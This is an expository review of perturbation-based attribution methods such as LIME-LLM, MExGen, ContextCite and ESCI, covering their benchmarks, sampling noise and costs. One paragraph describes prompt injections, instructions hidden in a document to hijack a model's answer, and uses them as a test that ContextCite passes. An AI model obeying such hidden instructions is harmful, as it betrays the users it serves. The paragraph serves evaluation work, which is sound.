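LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets, ahead of even integrated gradients, which has access to the model's internals. Mihaila and colleagues describe this as a 34% to 135% improvement over LIME and a gain in explanation fidelity. But the scores measure agreement with highlights, which is evidence of plausibility, so they cannot show that LIME-LLM reflects the classifiers' reasoning more accurately.

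The lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 is also very small, at 0.016. If scores for individual sentences have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 sentences has a standard error of about 0.03, almost twice the lead. The confidence intervals in the paper's results table cover only LIME's variation between random seeds. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-ranked words are highlighted, LIME-LLM scored below both integrated gradients and Partition SHAP on SST-2.

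### Why LIME scored below chance

LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, whereas an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5. LIME therefore consistently ranked highlighted words below the others, which requires some information about which words they are. This conflicts with the explanation from Mihaila and colleagues, who argue that deletions break the text and so give no signal when the task is to judge grammar. Reversing the sign of every attribution would raise LIME's score to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, higher than LIME-LLM's on both.

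Broken text is an unlikely cause for another reason. Partition SHAP also deletes words, and it scored slightly above chance on all three datasets.

This pattern could come from a simple error, explaining the wrong class. By default, LIME's text software explains class 1, whichever class the model predicts. In CoLA, class 1 is "acceptable", but all the test sentences were unacceptable. In the public release of HateXplain, it is "normal", but all the test posts were hateful or offensive. The attributions for these two datasets would then point the wrong way. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive", so about half the explanations would be reversed and the average would be near 0.5, however good LIME really is. The actual scores were 0.255 for CoLA, 0.336 for HateXplain and 0.510 for SST-2. Mihaila and colleagues say they ran the official software with default parameters, but they don't report which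 class they used, so this remains a guess. Rerunning LIME on the predicted class would settle the question.

The paper reports a bandwidth of 0.75 for LIME, whereas LIME's text software uses 25. This may be only an error in the description. If the experiment did use 0.75, the ridge penalty would have shrunk the coefficients nearly to zero, making them unreliable but not reversing them.

LLiMe's scores need similar caution. It failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked paraphrases of toxic text. That leaves seven posts out of 50, too few to say much about the method. On SST-2, where it never failed, it scored 0.439, also below chance. Mihaila and colleagues blame paraphrases that change several things at once, but such changes should usually pull a score towards 0.5, not below it.

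### How the generator shapes the explanation

Boundary infilling can make a word look important when the classifier ignores it. Imagine a classifier that searches for negative words, returns 0.05 for "positive" if it finds one and returns 0.95 otherwise. It rates "The pasta was delicious" at 0.95 only because the sentence contains nothing negative. Suppose LIME-LLM masks "delicious" for its boundary samples and the language model writes "awful", while the neutral samples replace "pasta" with "soup":

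| Text | Output for "positive" |
|---|---|
| The pasta was delicious | 0.95 |
| The soup was delicious | 0.95 |
| The pasta was awful | 0.05 |

The surrogate gives "delicious" a coefficient of 0.90 and "pasta" a coefficient of 0, ignoring the ridge penalty. Yet the classifier would react the same way if the language model had replaced "pasta" with "garbage". "Delicious" gets all the credit because the method masked that word. LIME would give every word a coefficient of zero, since no deletion changes the output. A person would highlight "delicious", so LIME-LLM would match human highlights better than LIME, even though LIME describes the role of the original words more accurately. The real network that called "food." negative without any adjective seems to have worked roughly this way.

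How serious this is depends on where the prior attributions come from. If they reflect a general idea of which words carry sentiment, the method builds in an answer before using any information from the classifier. People draw on the same general idea when they highlight words.

The highlights may not be fully independent of language models either. HateXplain came with highlights by human annotators. For SST-2 and CoLA, the main text of the paper reports that two people labelled the test sentences independently, but the appendix says they verified highlights generated by a language model. That model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same family as the one that wrote the infills. If the two people mostly accepted its highlights, related models influenced both the explanations and the highlights used to judge them.

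Changing the generator changed the results even though the classifiers stayed the same. Mihaila and colleagues also tried different weights, using Claude to write the samples:

| Version of LIME-LLM | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, combined weight | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1, combined weight | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, combined weight | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |
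| Claude, word overlap only | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| Claude, embeddings only | 0.697 | 0.599 | 0.587 |

With GPT-4.1 as the generator, LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 fell by about 0.10, which put it below integrated gradients. All three generators still beat the reported LIME scores, but those LIME scores are doubtful.

The paper states that the combined weight consistently improves fidelity, but that weight was best only on HateXplain. Word overlap did better on CoLA and embeddings did better on SST-2, which makes some sense because grammar depends on exact words and sentiment depends more on meaning. Averaged over the datasets, the three weights were nearly tied, at 0.635, 0.629 and 0.628. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that embedding-based weights improve explanations, though the idea is reasonable.

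The small number of samples is another concern. A sentence with 20 distinct words has 21 unknown coefficients, including the intercept, so 20 samples cannot determine them all, even if the classifier only adds up word scores. The estimates therefore also depend on the regression's penalty and the choice of masks, which increases the influence of a rule that more often masks words already thought important.

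Using few samples saves queries to the classifier, which helps if its owner charges for each one, but most of the computation moves to the generator. LIME-LLM took about 58 minutes for the 150 sentences, or 23 seconds each, with one call to Claude per sentence. LLiMe took 11 hours and made 3,550 calls.

No independent group appears to have replicated either method's results. The outside test of LLiMe is in the paper that introduced LIME-LLM, and the comparisons of xspells with XPROAX and XPROB are in the papers that introduced those newer methods. None of these comparisons used a classifier whose important words were known in advance, unlike Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of LIME on small logistic regressions and decision trees. A test with such a classifier would show whether fluent neighbours help recover what the classifier relies on, without using human highlights or deleted words as the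 standard.

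## Applying the method to models that write text

To apply LIME to a model that writes text, the user has to choose what number the surrogate predicts, and this choice affects which parts of the prompt look important. Prompts tend to be far longer than film reviews, so most adaptations remove phrases, sentences or passages instead of single words.

### Turning an answer into a number

One option is to keep the original answer and measure how likely the model is to write it after the altered prompt. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability of its tokens. If the original answer $y$ has $\ell$ tokens and $x$ is the altered prompt, the number is

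$$S_{\text{prob}}(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. For a one-token answer, this is simply the log-probability of a class. The measurement takes a single pass through the model, which doesn't have to write anything. But it needs the model's probabilities, and an API that reveals only the few likeliest tokens at each position may not be enough, because the original words can become very unlikely once part of the prompt is missing.

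If the probabilities are hidden, the user can let the model write a new answer $y'$ to the altered prompt and measure its similarity to the original:

$$S_{\text{sim}}(x)=\mathrm{sim}(y',y).$$

The similarity may be the cosine between two sentence embeddings, or BERTScore, which pairs tokens from the two answers by the similarity of their vectors. It may also come from a separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

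These measures can rank the parts of a prompt differently. Take the prompt "The museum is closed on Mondays. Reply formally. Can I visit on Monday?", with invented numbers:

| Sentence removed | New answer | Probability of the original answer | Similarity of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No, the museum is closed on Mondays. | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The museum is closed on Mondays. | Yes, the museum is open on Mondays. | 0.02 | 0.92 |
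| Reply formally. | Nope, the museum's shut on Mondays. | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Removing the fact lowers the answer's total log-probability by $\ln(0.80/0.02)=3.69$, and removing the instruction lowers it by $\ln(0.80/0.10)=2.08$, so the fact ranks first. The similarity measure gives the fact a score of 0.08 and the instruction 0.20, so the instruction ranks first. Changing "closed" to "open" barely affects the similarity because most of the other words stay the same.

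A user who wants to know why the model said no would prefer the first ranking. But log-probability still gives the instruction more than half the fact's score, even though the museum is closed in both answers. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that log-probability falls sharply when the model would express the same idea in other words. A model that checks whether one answer implies another would do better here, because the informal answer implies the original one and "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" contradicts it.

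Real attributions also depend on the measure. When the explained model's probabilities are hidden, the SHAP software has a second summarisation model estimate how likely the original summary is, given the new one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these attributions with those based on the explained model's own probabilities. The cosine similarity was about 0.61 for news summaries and 0.78 for question answering, where 1 would mean the same relative scores. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because explanations based on it performed best when tested with other measures.

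In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at one company, 55% to 60% thought that explanations based on BERTScore better showed how the model had produced a summary, while about 35% chose those based on log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that explanations may sometimes be no worse when only the model's text is available. But the participants could not observe how the model worked, so their answers are evidence only of how plausible the explanations seemed.

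Users often want to explain one statement in a long answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures the probability of that statement given the altered prompt and the answer up to that point. This isolates the statement but can miss its source, because the model can also draw on the earlier part of the answer. If the first sentence of an answer gives a date and the third repeats it, the model can copy the date from the first, so removing the source from the prompt may barely affect the third sentence's probability. The same thing happens within a sentence. Once the museum answer has begun with "No", the model can easily predict the word "closed" even without the fact.

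### When the same prompt gives different answers

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This adds to the variation from choosing masks at random. Scoring by log-probability largely avoids the added variation because the original answer stays fixed. With similarity scores, even an unaltered prompt would rarely score 1.00 on a second try.

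Suppose similarity scores for answers to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 0.15. If a user compares one answer from the full prompt with one from an altered prompt, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of $0.15\sqrt{2}=0.21$, much larger than the effect of 0.08 in the museum example. If the user averages the scores of 40 answers to each prompt, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.034, and an effect of 0.08 would usually be detectable.

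In LIME's regression, randomness in the model's answers adds to the mismatch between the model and the surrogate. If the typical mismatch is 0.10 and the answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined variance is $0.10^2+0.15^2=0.0325$, compared with 0.01 for the mismatch alone. LIME then needs 3.25 times as many calls for the same accuracy. It is better to use those calls for new masks than for repeating old ones, since new masks average out both kinds of variation.

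Making the model always pick the most likely token removes most of the randomness, but it can also make the similarity change abruptly, because a slight shift between two nearly tied words can change the whole continuation. Picking tokens this way is also not perfectly repeatable. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that rounding on graphics processors can slightly change the log-probabilities even when the text is the same.

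Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with random answers by comparing whole sets of them. They replace one word of the prompt with a near-synonym suggested by GPT-4, and their sample code collects 40 answers to each version. They turn the answers into embeddings and compute the energy distance between the two sets,

$$E=2\,\bar d(Y,Y')-\bar d(Y,Y)-\bar d(Y',Y'),$$

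where $Y$ and $Y'$ are the answers to the original and altered prompts and $\bar d$ is the average cosine distance between pairs. If the swap has no effect, all three averages are about the same and $E$ is close to zero. The code then shuffles the 80 answers between the two sets 500 times. If shuffled sets often give an equally large distance, the difference could easily be chance.

In an example with a patient's medical notes, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. A ranking alone would have shown the same five words without this warning. Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words of a prompt by their effect on seven models and found that the rankings agreed weakly, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. They attribute this to differences between the models. But if most of the effects are no larger than the noise, two runs on the same model might agree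 just as weakly. Repeating the ranking on one model would help test this.

This method mostly avoids broken text and doesn't use random masks. The result still depends on the choice of neighbourhood, which here is the set of synonyms GPT-4 suggests. The paper's definition of sensitivity divides the change in the answers by the size of the swap, but the published algorithm omits that step, so a word may score higher only because it has no close synonym. Near-synonyms also test the model's sensitivity to wording rather than its reliance on information. Replacing "closed" with "shut" in the museum prompt would leave the answers unchanged and give "closed" a score near zero, although the answers depend on that word. With one synonym per word, a 60-word prompt takes 2,440 calls.

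### Removing sentences instead of words

Most adaptations of LIME to long prompts change the unit of removal, for example from words to sentences. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the grammar of the others intact, and the result often resembles an ordinary shortened document. It can still make a later sentence unclear. If "The museum is closed on Mondays" is deleted, "It opens at ten on other days" no longer has a clear subject. Rezaee and colleagues argue that sentence-level removal reduces broken syntax and unfamiliar input, but their experiments don't include a word-level version of LIME to measure the reduction against.

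Larger units also suit a linear surrogate better. A word-level surrogate cannot represent the way "not" reverses "good", but when both words are in the same sentence, each sample keeps or removes them together. The surrogate still can't represent interactions between sentences. Suppose an answer depends on two sentences, and each sample keeps each of them independently with probability one half. The surrogate gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.5 whether the answer needs both sentences or only one of the two. The coefficients therefore can't distinguish a repeated fact from two facts that the model has to combine.

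Scoring whole sentences hides detail within them. Rauba and colleagues describe a legal question where the answer was sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. A single score for the sentence containing the name would not reveal this, because the same sentence also describes the alleged offence.

The number of units also determines the cost. For a prompt of 2,000 words in 100 sentences, the calls would be:

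| Method | Words as units | Sentences as units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2,001 | 101 |
| LIME with its default sample | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten samples per unit | 20,000 | 1,000 |

With words as units, LIME's default sample of 5,000 masks provides only 2.5 observations per coefficient and also requires a lot of computation. If the prompt has about 2,700 tokens and LIME removes half of them on average, the model must process nearly 7 million tokens over 5,000 calls. Measuring similarity with 200-token answers requires it to generate another million tokens. Collecting 40 answers per mask would bring the total to 200,000 calls.

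### Methods from 2023 and 2024

Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, added tools for generative models in version 0.7. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani and Yang, 2023) presents these tools with example applications but no benchmark. Captum's version of LIME lets users define the units and set the number of samples. It fits the surrogate to the summed log-probability of the original answer's tokens, so it does not work with an API that returns only text. Users can avoid broken sentences by choosing large units, but the neighbourhood and random sampling are the same as in the original LIME.

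*SyntaxShap* (2024) keeps words as units and computes a variant of Shapley values instead of fitting a surrogate. It selects combinations of words using a dependency tree, which records which words in a sentence depend on which others. This grammar-based rule replaces LIME's random choice of masks, but the words left after masking may still not form a sentence. The rule reduces the number of combinations to consider, but it also removes the guarantee that the attributions sum to the prediction.

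MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores whole sentences first and then splits the most important ones, usually no more than three, into phrases or words. Its version of LIME takes ten samples per unit and removes at most three units at a time. In the 100-sentence prompt, the first round takes 1,000 calls. If the top three sentences then split into five phrases each, there are 112 units and the second round takes another 1,120 calls. The total is 2,120, compared with 20,000 for treating every word separately. But MExGen splits only the high-scoring sentences, so it would miss a name in a low-scoring one.

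They tested explanations by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how far the output changed. Higher scores are better:

| Task and model | MExGen's LIME | Local Shapley | Leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
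| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe their version of LIME as consistently the best, but Local Shapley, which considers only combinations of neighbouring units, beat it on one of the five tests. On three of the tests, it led leave-one-out by only a small margin, though it used about ten times as many calls per round. The tests favour methods that remove text, as earlier deletion tests did, and they used the same measure of the output as the explanations.

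On XSUM summaries by DistilBart, MExGen's version of LIME outperformed Captum's, although both used the same text units and Captum was allowed at least as many model calls. The advantage therefore probably came from how MExGen chooses and weights its samples. Filling the gaps left by removed text with BERT's predictions had no measurable benefit.

MExGen reduces broken text when it removes sentences, though removing phrases and words brings some of it back. It replaces LIME's bandwidth with a limit on how many units can be missing. The user still has to choose a neighbourhood, and the samples are still random.

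In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use sentences throughout and remove far more of them. The method keeps each sentence with probability one half and weights all samples equally, so it has no kernel bandwidth to set. It uses lasso to fit the surrogate to the log odds of the original answer, $\log(p/(1-p))$, because a linear model suits an unbounded quantity better than a probability between 0 and 1. For long answers, where $p$ is tiny, the log odds are almost the same as the log-probability.

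In one example, ContextCite used 32 samples to explain an answer based on a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations. Lasso can if nearly all the coefficients are zero, and here only two sentences mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changes the answer's probability by at least a factor of two, and found that there are usually few of them in summarisation and question answering.

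ContextCite was tested on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Even with 32 samples, it matched or beat attention, gradients, embedding similarity and leave-one-out. One score measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the sentences each method ranked highest. The other measured how well the attributions predicted the effects of random removals, which suits ContextCite because its surrogate is fitted to random removals.

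A more independent test used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model's answer. When such an attack succeeds, the cause of the answer is known in advance. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. The test resembles those Ribeiro and colleagues ran on models whose important words they knew, though an injection that overrides everything else is easy to find.

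Small samples make weaker influences harder to identify. With only 32 random masks, some sentences will appear and disappear together by chance. Each of the 98 sentences typically has a correlation of about 0.45 with the sentence that most closely matches its pattern, compared with 0.16 for 256 masks. A second run could therefore attribute part of one sentence's influence to another. ContextCite greatly reduces broken grammar, but its explanations can still change with the random seed.

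ContextCite's neighbourhood is very wide, since the average sample lacks half the context. This helps when the context repeats a fact. If two of 100 sentences contain the same fact, often none of MExGen's 1,000 samples will remove both, so neither sentence looks important. ContextCite removes both in a quarter of its samples. With five copies, MExGen can never remove them all. ContextCite does so in one sample out of 32, but if the answer's probability falls from 1 to 0 only when all five are gone, a surrogate fitted to the probability gives each copy a coefficient of only about 0.06.

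*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out, but the two can disagree even with unlimited samples when the context repeats a fact. AttriBoT reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out by testing groups of sources together and by replacing the original model with a smaller one, which makes the attributions less accurate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's regression to individual tokens. Lasso still allows fewer samples than tokens, but removing individual tokens produces the broken text that removing whole sentences was meant to avoid.

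### A sentence-level LIME in 2026

Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME to sentences as a baseline for their own method, ESCI. They explained biographies that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote from lists of short facts. The prompts averaged about 15 sentences. A 15-sentence prompt has 32,768 possible masks, and LIME sampled 1,000. The surrogate was a lasso regression, and cross-validation set its penalty. One version of LIME used the log-probability of a sentence in the original biography, and a text-only version used the BERTScore between that sentence and a newly written biography.

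Their weighting formula omits the factor of 2 that LIME normally uses. With a bandwidth of 0.25, a prompt that has lost half its sentences therefore gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50. Two sentence-level versions of LIME can thus use different neighbourhoods even when their stated settings are the same.

ESCI trains a network on 20,000 prompts and the target model's answers to them, then uses that network to train a second one that picks the prompt sentences relevant to a given answer. Training takes about 30 hours on two graphics processors, but explaining another prompt requires no further calls to the target model. LIME makes 1,000 calls per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. ESCI also draws no random masks when explaining a prompt, but Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that it finds associations in observed answers and does not model causes.

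To test an explanation, they kept only the selected sentences and measured how much of the target sentence's content survived in the model's new answer. They then removed the selected sentences instead and subtracted the amount that survived. A larger gap is better. The results for Llama depended heavily on how they measured survival:

| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-probability |
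|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to score the sentences | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Matching names, numbers and words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME had the largest gap by entailment and by embedding similarity. Word matching, which never queries the model, had clearly the largest gap by log-probability but did much worse by entailment. The biographies repeat many facts almost word for word, so keeping the matching facts makes the original wording likely. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main test for this reason. The version of LIME with access to log-probabilities scored 0.149 by entailment, compared with 0.123 for sentence-level leave-one-out.

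These comparisons do not control for how many sentences each method selects. An explanation that selected the entire prompt would score very well while explaining nothing, because keeping the selection would preserve the full answer and removing it would leave the model with no facts. Some of LIME's lead could therefore come from selecting more sentences.

Asking models to explain their own answers gave mixed results. When Gemma scored how important each prompt sentence was to its answer, the gap by entailment was 0.289, above the 0.250 for text-only LIME. Llama's gap was only 0.066, half of LIME's score on the same model.

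Word matching also illustrates a distinction that Cohen-Wang and colleagues emphasise, between the source that caused a statement and the source that supports it. In one biography, Llama wrote that a baseball player was born in 1968, although the prompt gave 1969. No sentence in the prompt supports 1968, but the sentence with the birth date probably led to it. An attribution method should find that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence should find nothing.

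Sentence-level LIME avoids much of the broken grammar, but it still requires choosing a bandwidth and still uses random masks. The text-only version is also affected by randomness in the model's answers. The models in these tests are small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters for MExGen and 9 billion for sentence-level LIME, and they usually answer directly.

To explain a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, the user would also have to choose between keeping the original reasoning and having the model generate new reasoning for each masked prompt. If the user keeps the original reasoning, the final answer may hardly change, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. Generating new reasoning each time makes the calls longer and the answers more variable.

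### Averaging over every possible token

Shilpika and colleagues avoid deletion and random sampling by averaging over every token that could stand at a given position. For a prompt $p$ and an answer $r$, the attribution of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v B_i(v)\,P(r\mid p_{i\to v})}.$$

Here $p_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$, and $B_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to $v$ at that position, given the rest of the prompt. A generative model predicts only forwards, so the method obtains $B_i(v)$ from Bayes' rule. For each $v$, it multiplies the probability of $v$ given the preceding tokens by the probability of the later tokens given $v$ and the preceding tokens, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

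The method resembles input marginalisation, but it uses the explained model to estimate how likely each substitute is. Unlikely substitutes that break the sentence therefore get little weight, and the user does not have to choose a bandwidth or number of samples. The method needs a great deal of computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely tokens in future. The method also needs full log-probabilities, which most commercial APIs do not provide.

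Shilpika and colleagues' method has the same problem with predictable words as input marginalisation. If the model gives the original token a probability of $q$, the attribution cannot exceed $\log(1/q)$, however much the answer depends on that token. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to predict, except in older models such as GPT-2. They interpreted this as a sign of how well a model has learned its training data, but the formula itself prevents easily predicted tokens from getting high positive scores.

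Negative scores can suggest useful edits. Llama 3.2 1B gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", which its tokeniser splits into "Pass" and "age". The second token had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence", the end of "Sentence", above it. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with LIME and four others on six models, and reported that it was usually better than the others or close to them. They used only seven prompts and no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence of an advantage on larger models. Like leave-one-out, the method changes only one token at a time, so it can miss the influence of a fact that the prompt repeats.
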